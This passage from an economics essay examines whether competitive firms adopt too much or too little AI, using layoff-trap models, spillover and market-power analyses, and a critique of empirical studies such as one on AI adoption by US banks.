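N identical firms sell the same product. Each firm has L jobs, and a job costs w if a person does it and c if AI does it, so automating a job saves s = w − c. Firms automate the easiest jobs first. A firm that automates a share α of its jobs spends kLα²/2 in total on fitting AI into the business, so the next job adds kα to that cost.

A displaced worker recovers a share η of the lost pay, from a new job or from benefits. Workers spend a share λ of their income on this sector's product, so each automated job removes the following amount of spending from the sector:

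ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Each firm produces the same amount whether people or AI do the work, and the price adjusts until everything sells. The firms therefore split total spending equally, and a firm that automates a job loses only ℓ/N of revenue. It continues until the wage saving minus this loss equals the cost of automating the next job. Firms that maximised their joint profit would count all of ℓ. As long as both shares lie between 0 and 1, the results are:

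- Firms' own choice: (s − ℓ/N)/k
- Cooperative optimum: (s − ℓ)/k
- Gap: ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

Suppose there are seven firms with 1,000 jobs each. A worker costs $100,000 a year and AI costs $30,000, so automating a job saves $70,000. Displaced workers recover 30% of their pay, so each loses $70,000 a year. They would have spent half of that in this sector, so ℓ is $35,000, of which each firm bears $5,000. If k equals one year's wage, $100,000, the next job costs $35,000 to automate when a firm has already automated 35% of its jobs, and $65,000 when it has automated 65%.

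Each firm stops after automating 65% of its jobs, when automating one more would cost as much as the $65,000 it would bring in. As a group, the firms would do best if they all stopped at 35%. Each would then earn $6.1 million a year more than without AI, compared with $1.6 million more at 65%. Workers also lose from the extra automation. Their total income, including what displaced workers recover, is 75.5% of its original level at 35% automation and 54.5% at 65%.

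### Why foresight doesn't help

Suppose the seven firms agree to stop automating at 35%, and one secretly goes on to 65%. It gains $4.5 million and costs the other six $1.5 million each, or $9 million in all. If the other six have already broken the agreement, the last firm still gains $4.5 million by going from 35% to 65%. Its rivals' layoffs reduce its revenue by the same amount whatever it does, so they don't change its best choice. A firm that foresees the whole fall in demand therefore automates just as much as one that doesn't.

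The gap grows with the number of firms because each one bears a smaller share of the demand loss it causes. With the same figures, a monopolist would automate 35% of jobs, two firms would each automate 52.5%, and a hundred firms would each automate almost 70%.

The number of firms can determine whether they automate at all. Suppose each worker earns $100,000 and would spend all of it in the sector, AI can do the same job for $70,000 with no installation cost, and displaced workers recover no income. Automating a job saves the firm $30,000 but removes $100,000 of spending from the sector. With three firms, each bears $33,333 of that loss, so none automates. With four, each bears $25,000, so they all automate every job and together lose $70,000 per job. A fourth firm that foresees this may stay out of the market, which leaves the other three with high profits and no automation.

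Lower wages narrow the gap between the share of jobs firms automate and the cooperative optimum. If layoffs pushed the wage down to $80,000 in the seven-firm example, firms would automate 46% of jobs, while the cooperative optimum would be 22%. The gap would close only if wages fell to the $30,000 that AI costs.

### Better AI and better jobs

More productive AI gives firms a second reason to automate. If AI produces 10% more than a person in the same job, a firm that automates more than its rivals wins some of their sales. In the seven-firm example, with another $1 billion a year of spending from outside the sector, firms would automate 78% of jobs instead of 65%. All seven expand equally, so none gains market share, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call a Red Queen effect.

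The cooperative optimum stays at 35% only because it depends on the firms' total revenue, which equals what customers spend, however much the firms produce. At 78% automation, output is about 8% higher than with human workers, but the benchmark doesn't count this gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their welfare measure understates the gain to consumers. They present the result as a distortion of firms' incentives and don't claim that better AI makes society worse off overall.

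Making AI easier to install can also remove the gap. If k falls to 0.3 of a year's wage, firms automate every job, which is also what would maximise their joint profit. Workers then lose more than before, even though firms no longer automate more than is best for them as a group.

The gap changes sign if displaced workers move to better-paid jobs. Suppose they end up earning $120,000, so that η is 1.2. Each automated job now adds $10,000 to spending in the sector, but the firm that automates it receives only about $1,400 of that. Firms automate 71% of jobs, while 80% would maximise their joint profit.

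Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this case possible, since building data centres and power plants is creating skilled jobs. They think η is below 1 in most economies because research on earlier layoffs found large, lasting earnings losses. But those studies followed the people who lost their jobs, whereas demand depends on what all workers earn. If the new jobs go to other people, spending can hold up even if the displaced workers' earnings never recover.

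### Who gains when prices fall

Output is fixed in the baseline model, so lower spending only lowers the price, and buyers gain what the firms lose in revenue. The paper's two benchmarks leave this gain out. The next table adds it to the effects of raising automation from 35% to 65% in all seven firms, which displaces another 2,100 workers. Under the table's assumptions, any pay those workers recover comes from new jobs, where they produce as much as they earn.

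| Group | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Owners of the seven firms | −$31.5 million |
| Buyers, through lower prices | +$73.5 million |
| Workers, through lower income | −$147 million |
| Total | −$105 million |

The total is still a loss of $105 million, because the extra AI and its installation cost $168 million while the displaced workers produce only $63 million elsewhere. The loss arises because people who could be producing something are idle, not because spending falls.

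Suppose instead that the displaced workers' free time is worth as much to them as the pay they lose, perhaps because they care for relatives. They are no worse off, and the same step is a gain of $42 million. Spending, prices and profits are identical in the two cases, so we can't tell from the gap between the two automation rates whether society gains or loses.

If displaced workers' free time has no such value, even the monopolist's 35% is too much automation. The monopolist saves a wage of $100,000 on each job it automates, but society gains only the $30,000 of output that the displaced worker produces elsewhere. AI also costs $30,000 per job, before installation, so automation brings society no net gain. The monopolist automates less than competing firms do because it wants to keep its customers' spending, and therefore its price, high.

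Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that over-automation is a pure loss that harms both workers and owners. Both groups lose in the model, but customers from outside the sector gain. The paper also suggests looking for falling profits during mass layoffs as evidence of the trap. That test could miss the trap, since profits in the seven-firm example end up higher than before AI. It could also indicate a trap where there is none, because ordinary price competition reduces profits too.

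### Where the missing money goes

An appendix to the paper responds to the objection that spending lost in one sector will turn up in another. It argues that wealthy owners already have the everyday goods they want, so they save extra income or spend it on luxuries. Mass-market firms can't quickly switch to making luxuries, and many displaced workers earn less for years.

The first two points explain why a particular sector doesn't get its revenue back. They don't establish a loss to society, because luxury producers gain what mass-market firms lose. Lasting earnings losses seriously harm workers and may also mean their skills are going to waste, but that would be true even if firms had no rivals.

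Economists have made a similar objection to a February 2026 scenario by Citrini Research, in which AI layoffs set off an economic crisis. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht argues that every dollar of output is someone's income. If less of it goes to workers, more goes to the owners of capital, who spend some and save the rest. Their savings pay for investment, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies are spending on data centres.

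This objection also applies to the layoff model. Suppose the owners and the contractors who install the AI also spend half of their income in the sector. In the seven-firm example, their spending then replaces the $35,000 that disappears with each job. This closes the gap between the firms' own choice and the cooperative optimum, and both are 70%.

Output can fall even though all of it is someone's income. If owners want to save more than firms want to invest, sales can fall until incomes are low enough that the two amounts match. Normally a lower interest rate prevents this by encouraging people to spend and firms to invest.

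Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that if interest rates can adjust freely, the demand loss is only a transfer and doesn't justify a tax. They argue that the loss is real if rates are already near zero or if displaced workers can't borrow. These are the right conditions, but their model can't be used to test the argument because it has no saving, investment or interest rate, and its output never falls. They call the interest-rate argument a "robustness argument" for that reason.

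Automation can lower consumption even when prices and wages adjust freely. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) compares economies in which households can't insure themselves against a loss of skills. In the pessimistic scenario, AI displaces many low-skilled workers, makes it harder for them to move up, and benefits relatively few owners. Consumption and the capital stock are then lower than they would be without automation.

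That scenario also assumes that AI makes existing equipment obsolete. At the level of automation firms choose, equipment loses about 18% of its value each year, compared with 6% without AI. Consumption rises if AI instead raises productivity more, makes less equipment obsolete and is more widely owned. A rough comparison with US data puts the economy near the boundary between the two scenarios. Bayraktar doesn't treat lower consumption as proof of inefficiency, since showing inefficiency would require a separate welfare benchmark.

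### When displaced workers cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, study one of the two conditions directly. In their model, displaced workers need time to move into new work and can borrow only a limited amount in the meantime. Automation reduces these workers' income early in the transition, just when they reach their borrowing limit. Beraja and Zorzi show that firms ignore this harm.

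Suppose faster automation would cost a worker $20,000 this year but add $24,000 to the worker's income three years from now. At a market interest rate of 5%, the later gain is worth $20,700 today, so a worker who could borrow at that rate would come out ahead. But a worker who can't borrow might be so short of money that they would accept a loan even at 20% a year. For that worker, the later gain is worth only $13,900 today. Firms plan their investments using the market rate, so they automate too quickly for such workers.

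The government in the model can tax automation but can't fully make up for the workers' lack of credit. Beraja and Zorzi find that the government should slow automation even if it doesn't want to redistribute income. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that the best policy would raise welfare by 4%, and found that slowing automation would bring important gains even with generous social insurance.

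This argument for social overinvestment is stronger than the layoff trap because it specifies which market is missing and who bears the loss. It doesn't depend on competition, since a firm with no rivals would ignore the same hardship. It also concerns the speed of automation more than its final level, because displaced workers no longer need to borrow against their future pay once they have moved into new jobs.

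### When weak demand causes a slump

The other condition is that interest rates can't fall far enough. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), a working paper from Pompeu Fabra University, models an economy in which weak demand reduces output and employment. In the model, workers spend everything they earn, owners of capital save part of their income, and wages in money terms adjust slowly.

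Suppose output is 100 and machines do 40% of the tasks, so owners receive 40 and workers receive 60. Workers spend all 60, and owners' consumption and firms' investment make up the other 40. AI then raises the machines' share of tasks to 43%. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, owners' consumption and firms' investment still total 40. That 40 must now equal 43% of output, so output falls to 93. Owners still receive 40, but workers' income drops from 60 to 53.

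At full employment, the same automation would eventually have raised output by 10%. Fornaro and Wolf call this a "paradox of productivity" because each firm cuts its costs by automating, but so much demand may disappear that even the firms that automate sell less. The missing output is a real loss because it benefits no buyer, unlike the fall in prices in the layoff model.

The central bank can turn the slump into a boom if it keeps the economy at full employment. Investment rises first, as firms build equipment for automation. Workers consume less at first because their share of income falls before output has grown much, but they eventually consume more than before. The problem in this model is therefore too little spending, and the best response needn't involve less AI.

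Monetary policy faces two difficulties, the first of which is inflation. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so wages must fall relative to prices if everyone is to stay employed. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so this happens through higher prices. According to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026), Kevin Warsh, President Trump's nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, argued instead that AI's productivity gains would let the Fed cut rates without causing inflation. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, inflation rises at first and later falls slightly below target, as new equipment makes workers more productive. Warsh's argument therefore fits the later years better than the early ones.

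The second difficulty comes after the investment boom. Because workers receive a smaller share of income, consumption is weaker, and the central bank needs a lower interest rate to keep everyone employed. If that rate is below zero, the bank may be unable to reach it, a situation economists call a liquidity trap. Fornaro and Wolf's simulated economy falls into one, but it starts with a real interest rate of only 0.5% on bonds. An economy that started with a higher rate would have more room to cut.

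Finviz reported that the economist MacDonell, responding to the Citrini scenario, said the US was far from a liquidity trap and the Federal Reserve could still cut rates. If so, the US did not meet the near-zero condition at the time. It could still meet it later, since the danger in Fornaro and Wolf's model comes only after the investment boom ends. Fornaro and Wolf say they aren't predicting a slump.

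Governments can also support demand by subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour. This raises workers' income and helps limit inflation by reducing firms' costs. But at full employment, the extra consumption leads the central bank to raise interest rates, which reduces investment.

### Why one region can get stuck

A central bank can't set a national interest rate to suit every city. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a region of service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that all use AI already. Each firm either keeps a full team of specialists to work with the AI or replaces part of the team with it. A full team makes the service more valuable, but the firm has to pay its wages even when business is slow. AI fees rise and fall with sales, and that money leaves the region.

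Suppose a firm with a full team keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI, and has a wage bill of $200,000. An automated firm keeps only 40 cents but has a wage bill of $100,000. Workers spend 60% of their pay locally, so average sales are $530,000 if every firm keeps its team and $470,000 if every firm automates.

| What the other firms do | Profit with a full team | Profit if automated |
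|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | $118,000 | $112,000 |
| Automate | $82,000 | $88,000 |

Each firm does best by doing what the others do, so either situation can last. All the firms would earn more with full teams, but a firm that rebuilt its team while the others stayed automated would lose $6,000. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, by contrast, firms automate regardless of what their rivals do. The difference matters for policy because, when firms follow each other, temporary support could be enough to bring the teams back. Once most firms had rebuilt them, the others would want to do the same.

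Banerjee and Wang also avoid the problem of falling prices. In their model, customers pay the same price for a given quality of service, so local buyers don't gain what the firms lose. But the money that leaves the region becomes income for AI suppliers elsewhere, and the model doesn't count the benefit to those suppliers or to the places where they spend it. It therefore explains how a region can end up with too much automation for its own good, but not whether the country as a whole has too much.

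## When would competitive firms adopt too little AI instead?

Firms adopt too little AI when others benefit from it in ways the firms can't charge for, as in the earlier example of a claims-handling method that rivals copied. Adoption can also be too low when a few sellers charge far more for AI than it costs them to supply.

William Nordhaus found in 2004 that innovators captured only about 3% of the total social return from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century (cited in Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026, *What is Generative AI Worth?*). If AI follows the same pattern, its private return is far below its value to society.

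However, firms that keep only a small share of the gains don't necessarily invest too little. In the earlier price-cutting example, the adopters kept nothing, yet an efficient number of firms adopted. Firms invest too little when the next investment would be worth making for society but not for the firm. That is most likely when a firm has to pay to find something out and others can then use the answer for free.

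### Knowledge that rivals can copy

Suppose it costs $10 million to find out whether AI can handle a certain kind of insurance claim, and the chance of success is one half. If it works, each of five insurers would save $15 million, and the other four could copy the first at no cost. An insurer that runs the trial expects to save $7.5 million, which is less than the trial costs, so none of them runs it, even though the five together would expect to save $37.5 million. A failed trial is useful too, because it spares the other four the cost of repeating it.

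Insurers may delay even a profitable trial, each waiting for a rival to run it. If each insurer stood to save $30 million, it would expect to gain $5 million by running the trial itself but $15 million if a rival ran it.

When a firm does research, some other firms usually learn from it, while others lose customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these effects using data that followed US firms over many years. They measured how close firms were in technology by the fields of their patents, and how close they were in the product market by the industries in which they sold. Makers of hospital scanners and phone cameras, for example, may use similar sensors but never compete for customers. Knowledge is spreading if research by a firm's technological neighbours makes the firm more productive, and product rivals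 are taking its business if their research lowers the firm's value.

A simple comparison could be misleading, because a breakthrough that makes research more promising for one firm often does the same for its neighbours. So Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others.

Knowledge spillovers were much larger than business stealing, and the social return to research was at least twice the private return. Smaller firms' research had a lower social return because they tend to work in technological niches, where fewer others can use what they learn. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the data to 2015 and found spillovers of broadly the same size, but the ratio of marginal social to private returns seemed to have risen from 3 to 4.

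These estimates apply better to AI developers' research than to other firms' decisions to buy AI. A firm that subscribes to a finished customer-service agent learns nothing its rivals couldn't learn by subscribing too. If the firm mainly uses the agent to win customers from those rivals, the social return may well be lower than the private one.

Many purchases fall between these cases. Digitopoly's *Private Returns on Technology Adoption* (2025) uses the term "co-invention" for the applications that firms invent when they adopt a new technology. An insurer that redesigns its claims process around AI is doing a kind of research, and rivals can learn from it by hiring its staff or watching its results. The estimates for research are therefore a better guide when a firm spends most of its AI budget on work like this than when it spends most of it on licences.

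### What users gain from chatbots

The best recent estimates of gains that sellers don't capture are for chatbots. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed about 1,900 American users, asking whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a random sum between $1 and $500. From the answers, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025. With 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion in 2025. The main sellers' worldwide consumer revenue was only about $14 billion in 2025.

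The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's later update, *What is generative AI worth?*, estimates the gain at $183 billion in July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March. Collis earlier estimated that consumers received about 93% of the gains from generative AI in 2024.

The survey's offers were hypothetical, and people's answers to such offers can be unreliable. The method may also understate the gain, since 12% of users refused even $500 and the calculation leaves out any value above that. Users varied widely around the average, and half would have given up AI for about $11.

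The survey measures the value of having any AI at all, which may be far more than the value of having one more model. People who used several tools didn't value AI significantly more than people who used one, perhaps because the tools are close substitutes. If so, a new chatbot could attract millions of users and add little to the total value. The $183 billion is weak evidence that developers invest too little in similar chatbots. It also provides little evidence about insurers or retailers that use AI in their own operations.

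### When rivals' adoption lowers the return

Firms may hold back because their rivals have already adopted. *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market* (Gans, 2022) models AI as a way to forecast demand. In the model, many small firms sell the same product at the market price, and they must hire workers before they know how strong demand will be. A firm without AI hires for average demand, while a firm with AI hires more when demand will be strong and less when it will be weak.

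In one of Gans's examples, with round figures, the price without AI is equally likely to be $50 or $150. Each firm makes 8,000 units either way and earns $400,000 on average. The first firm to use AI makes 4,000 units when the price will be low and 12,000 when it will be high, and earns $500,000 before paying for the AI. As more firms adopt, total output follows demand more closely and prices vary less. Once every firm has AI, the two prices are about $67 and $133, and AI is worth only about $44,000 to each firm. If AI cost $64,000, half the firms would adopt it.

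The average price stays at $100 in this example, so firms without AI neither gain nor lose when others adopt. More generally, the effect depends on α, which measures how strongly output responds to extra labour. When α is below one half, forecasting reduces average output and raises the average price, which helps firms without AI. Gans concludes that fewer firms then adopt than would maximise their joint profit.

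The proof leaves out the loss to existing adopters, who earn less as prices become steadier. In the example, where α is exactly one half, joint profit would be highest if about 23% of firms adopted, so 50% adoption is too high for the firms as a group. Gans's conclusion is reliable only if α is well below one half or few firms have adopted.

Society has no reason to change the number of adopters in either case. As in the price-cutting example, the change in prices only moves money between other firms and their customers.

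The model also has an information spillover. When firms with AI expect strong demand, they hire more workers and wages rise, so firms without AI can guess the forecast from wages. The guess is imperfect because a shortage of workers would also raise wages, but it improves as more firms adopt. This free information weakens the incentive to pay for AI, much as traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model have less reason to buy information they can already infer from prices. It also helps firms without AI match their output to demand, so their benefit is more than a transfer.

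Evidence on how firms respond to rivals is mixed. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment within a Bank of Italy survey that informed firms how many competitors used advanced technologies. Most firms had guessed too low. Each percentage-point rise in the share of competitors that a firm expected to adopt raised its own planned use of robots by 0.735 points. The effect on planned AI use was not significant, though a modest effect is possible. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of 12 EU countries in which domestic competitors spurred firms to adopt AI but foreign ones did not.

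Neither result suggests that rivals' adoption discourages firms from adopting, as it does in Gans's model. But a firm may follow its rivals because it has learned from them that AI works, or because it fears losing customers to them. The first reason points to a spillover and the second to business stealing. Neither study measured how adoption affected other firms' productivity or profits.

### When a few companies sell the AI

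The ten firms in the earlier example bought their sales agents for 20 each. Suppose an agent costs 20 to supply, and a single company sells them all. When n firms adopt, each will pay up to 100 − 8n. The seller earns the most by charging 60, and five firms adopt at that price.

The seller's markup of 40 happens to equal the Pigouvian charge, so adoption in the crowded-inbox version is already at the right level. Adding a tax of 40 would reduce adoption to two or three firms and cut the total gain from 200 to 168 or less. In the price-cutting version, the markup keeps adoption too low, as the charge did.

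*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that imports all its AI from one foreign seller. The seller charges each firm a fixed access fee and a usage fee on every unit of output. Suppose a unit costs $10 to make without AI, or $4 in skilled labour plus the usage fee with AI. With no access fee, the seller can charge up to $6 a unit before firms go back to producing without AI. If each firm has other fixed costs of $81,000 and buyers switch fairly readily between products (an elasticity of 3), the seller could instead charge $5 a unit and $19,000 for access.

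Rivals' adoption limits these fees because displaced workers accept lower wages, which makes the old method cheaper. If the old method's cost fell from $10 to $9 a unit, the seller could charge at most $5 a unit, even with no access fee.

Athey and Scott Morton find that the seller typically charges as much as it can without driving firms back to the old method. In their model, high fees reduce how much the economy uses AI, even though firms still adopt it. The usage fee raises prices, so customers buy less. The access fee reduces how many firms the market can support, and therefore how many products it offers. With the figures above, a $19,000 access fee would reduce the number of firms by 19%, even if customers' total spending stayed the same. If the government caps one fee, the seller can raise the other.

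Firms in this model also ignore that the fees go abroad and that displaced workers earn less, which can make adoption harmful to the country. Worldwide, the fees are income for the seller, and part of what workers lose goes to other employers or their customers, but the output and variety that the high fees prevent are lost to everyone.

### Why a tax can turn into a subsidy

*Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) combines market power with an external harm. Each firm tries to match a target that keeps changing, such as what shoppers will want next season. People rely on fresh observations, while AI relies heavily on records of what firms did before. Firms' choices become training data for later AI, but the choices AI makes add little new information because they mostly repeat patterns already in the records.

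The weight that AI gives to its own new information is

γ_A/(γ_S + γ_A + γ)

where γ_A is the precision of that information, γ_S the precision of public news, and γ the quality of the existing data. What a choice adds to the data depends on the square of this weight. In the calibrated model, γ_A is 8 and γ_S is 0. If γ is 72, the weight is 8/80, or 0.1. A person's weight is 1, so AI adds only 1% as much information as a person does.

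Firms that adopt AI ignore the harm their adoption does to future AI, so if competing companies sell AI at cost, firms adopt too much of it, and a tax would help. But where AI produces better data than people do, as when AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, adoption improves everyone's future AI, so competitive firms adopt too little. They may even remain without AI, because it is poor until enough firms use it.

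When a single seller of AI plans ahead, the case for a tax becomes a case for a subsidy. The seller charges more than cost to increase its profit, and adds a little more to protect the data its future sales depend on. In the calibrated model, this markup is larger than the tax that would correct the harm AI use does to future data, so too few firms use AI. The best policy is then a subsidy of about 11% of the price at first, falling to about 3%.

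The paper's abstract recommends a subsidy whenever the AI industry is concentrated, but its results don't support one in every such case. In the model, short-sighted sellers, who consider only current profit, choose a smaller markup the more of them there are. Suppose that at the best level of adoption, one more adopter would do $15 of harm. If a monopolist would want a markup of $30 at that level, it will sell too little AI. Three sellers would want only $10, so they will sell too much. In the paper's simulation with three short-sighted sellers, firms still adopt too much and a tax is needed.

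Several companies sell leading AI models, so the market looks more like the three-seller case, although real sellers do plan ahead. Even so, each has less reason than a monopolist to protect data that its rivals also use.

The size of the harm is also uncertain. The calibration uses a 2023 experiment in which researchers repeatedly trained an image generator only on the previous version's output, and a standard measure of error rose by about 300%. Developers can avoid much of this by keeping human data and filtering out poor output. According to the paper, newer reasoning models may also produce more new information. The paper sets γ_S to zero, which assumes that AI's choices add less to the data than people's do, however good the AI is.

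### Conditions for too much or too little adoption

Several of the conditions below can hold at once, so whether firms adopt too much or too little AI depends on which are strongest. The table includes two reversals from earlier models, one from Pinter's two-sector economy and one from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas.

| Condition | Likely result |
|---|---|
| AI wins customers from profitable rivals but does little for those customers | Too much adoption |
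| Outsiders bear part of the damage when AI fails | Too much |
| Many firms share a model, and damage grows faster than the number of failures | Too much use of that model |
| Displaced workers can't borrow while they look for new jobs | Adoption is too fast |
| AI's output makes future training data worse | Too much |
| AI's output makes future training data better | Too little |
| Rivals can copy what an adopter learns, including from its failures | Too little |
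| AI sellers charge well above cost | Too little, unless the markup offsets a harm |
| Growth in one sector keeps AI agents in another doing useful work | Too little in the first sector |
| Displaced workers move to better-paid jobs | Too little for the firms' joint profit |
| Adopters lose only what their customers gain from lower prices | Too much for the firms' joint profit, about right for society |

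## What does the evidence say about overinvestment in AI today?

To show that firms overinvest in AI, researchers would have to find that adoption raises the adopter's profit but lowers either the firms' joint profit or social welfare. They therefore need to measure the effects on rivals, customers and outsiders as well as on the adopter.

Most research on firms' use of AI measures only the effect on the adopter. High spending, weak returns and falling share prices are even weaker evidence of overinvestment. Firms may spend heavily because AI is worth it, and returns may be weak only because managers misjudged their own projects. Share prices may fall because investors expect competition to lower profits by passing the gains on to customers.

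### How much are firms spending on AI?

According to ABC 17 News, planned AI spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft rose from $230 billion for 2024 to over $320 billion for 2025. These companies supply much of the AI that others use, so their budgets are weak evidence of what an insurer or retailer spends.

The consultancy BCG surveyed 2,360 senior executives. They expected their companies to spend about 1.7% of revenue on AI in 2026, up from 0.8% in 2025, according to WICPA's *Survey* (2026), a summary by an accountants' association. In BCG's *AI Radar 2026* (2026), 94% of organisations said they would keep investing even if AI didn't pay off that year. That could mean companies are afraid to stop while their competitors keep investing, but continuing also makes sense if the investments take years to pay off. BCG sells advice on AI, and its survey records plans, which companies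 may not carry out.

When an AI project paid for out of profits fails, the firm's shareholders bear the loss. If the firm borrowed the money, its lenders may lose too, and enough failures at once could hurt firms that never invested in AI. None of these spending figures separates borrowed money from profits.

AI use is less widespread than the budgets suggest. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found from a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey that 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The most common use was in sales and marketing, reported by 52% of adopters, and some of the gains there probably come at rivals' expense.

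### Does AI pay off for the firms that adopt it?

*Firm Data on AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives and found gains in labour productivity that varied by sector. The average gain can be positive even if most firms see none. Both surveys rely on executives' own judgement, and an executive can't observe how the firm would have done without AI.

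The surveys also give different estimates of how many firms use AI at all. In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina (2026) warns that different measures of AI capture different things, such as inventing it or using it, and can lead to different conclusions.

Company accounts suggest larger gains. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compared large US companies from 2016 to 2025. Technology firms with moderate or high adoption had net profit margins 3 to 4 percentage points above those with minimal adoption, though the difference was statistically significant at only one of three adoption levels. The gains were larger outside the technology sector. But, as the paper acknowledges, the firms that expected to benefit most may have adopted AI most aggressively, in which case the comparison overstates what AI would do for a typical firm.

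*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that the firms most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour spending with about three cents of AI spending. Savings this large explain why firms adopt AI, but they aren't evidence that firms adopt too much. If AI cost 3% of a worker's wage instead of 30%, the seven firms in the layoff model would automate 92% of jobs, up from 65%, and the cooperative optimum would rise from 35% to 62%. The gap between the two would still be 30 percentage points, because it depends on how much demand each layoff removes, not on how much the firm saves.

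Experiments give a more reliable estimate of the private return. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments in online retail in which generative AI raised sales. However, the extra sales may have replaced later purchases or purchases in other categories. The experiments also don't measure how competitors would respond, for instance by cutting prices or adopting the same tools.

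### What happens to rivals when a firm adopts AI?

*How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms increased their sales and employment after adopting AI between 2017 and 2020. The study compared changes at adopters with changes at other firms over the same period. If the adopters took customers from the other firms, this comparison would count both the adopters' gains and the other firms' losses as a benefit of AI.

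*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) proposes a more direct test for business stealing. The test examines whether firms whose own work AI could do little to change do worse when rivals in the same industry and province are more exposed to AI. If they do, their rivals have probably taken some of their business. So far the paper has applied its methods only to simulated firms, so it provides no evidence that business stealing is happening.

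Data on firms show that one firm's AI expertise brings a small benefit to others. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) used about 49,000 annual records of US firms to study what happens when AI workers change employers. A 10% increase in the AI expertise that reaches a firm this way was associated with 0.05% higher sales from the same inputs, compared with 0.14% for a 10% increase in its own AI staff. Most of the benefit seemed to come from workers who had left firms with few layers of management. This is evidence that knowledge spreads, but the study could miss any business stealing, because firms that hire from each other don't necessarily compete for the same customers.

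Fake reviews are a clearer example of harm to rivals. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) suggests that as language models became cheaper and more capable, firms used generative AI to attack their competitors with fake criticism. Fake praise is riskier because a platform that detects it can easily see which firm benefits. Fake criticism can win customers from a rival by misleading them about which firm is better, so the customers gain nothing to offset the rival's loss. But this is fraud, so we can learn little from it about ordinary uses of AI.

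### Did generative AI make US banks less profitable?

Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, estimates how AI adoption affects both the adopting bank and other banks. Adopters' return on equity, which is profit divided by the owners' capital, fell by 4.28 percentage points. The average return on equity for all banks in the data was 10.8%. Adoption also seemed to raise profits at similar banks, so Kikuchi concludes that the social return is well above the private one. Taken at face value, this is evidence of too little adoption, but the paper's measure of social return counts only bank profits.

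Neither result is reliable. The data start with 809 bank holding companies, but the estimated fall in profit comes from comparing just 10 adopters with 36 other banks. The method, synthetic difference-in-differences, weights the other banks so that their past profits follow the same path as the adopters', then compares the two groups from 2023 onwards. With so few adopters, a bad year at one or two of them could account for much of the result.

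A bank counts as an adopter once one of its 2023 regulatory filings mentions any term on a list that includes "ChatGPT", "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor". This measure can include banks that don't use AI and miss banks that do. *Caught up in the AI rat race* explains that competitive pressure may lead firms to overstate their AI investments, but may also lead firms to understate them to avoid giving rivals useful information.

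The timing is also a problem because Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 and higher interest rates hurt some banks far more than others. If the 10 adopters were among those hurt more, the method could count that harm as an effect of AI.

Kikuchi's quarter-by-quarter results contradict the main claim. The adopters' profits were falling behind the comparison group's before the adopters first mentioned AI, which shouldn't happen if the comparison is sound. Their return on assets (profit divided by total assets) then rose from about 0.1 points below the comparison group to 0.3 points above it in the quarter of that first mention. Kikuchi suggests that the earlier decline was the cost of preparing for AI, but it's impossible to tell from the data whether the adopters had a bad year for some other reason.

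The paper's two results also conflict, because to measure the fall in adopters' profits, Kikuchi has to assume that their adoption doesn't affect the banks they are compared with. If adoption raises those banks' profits, as the second result implies, the comparison overstates the fall.

The spillover result relies on treating banks of similar size as "connected," whether or not they share an AI supplier or lend to each other. Large banks in the comparison were more likely to be adopters (4 of 12, against 6 of 34 smaller banks). If depositors moved their money to large banks in 2023, for example, those banks' profits would have risen just as their peers began to mention AI, and the increase could appear in the model as a spillover.

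Most of the spillover's size comes from the general tendency of similar banks' profits to move together, which can have many causes. Adoption by every bank would add about 1.1 points to return on equity according to the direct estimates, but the paper's total is 4.7. Almost all of the difference comes from multiplying by that tendency.

The reported sample sizes are also inconsistent. The paper reports 24,270 observations for the spillover estimates, but the data contain only 13,777 figures for return on equity. It gives the same 24,270 for large banks alone and for small banks alone.

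Kikuchi warns that banks are becoming "algorithmically coupled," so that a fault in a common model could hit them all at once. That may be true, but a rise in average profits at similar banks isn't evidence that their AI systems make the same errors, and the data don't show which models the banks use. The warnings from financial authorities described earlier don't provide that evidence either, since they aren't based on measured losses.

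### Do managers adopt AI because their rivals do?

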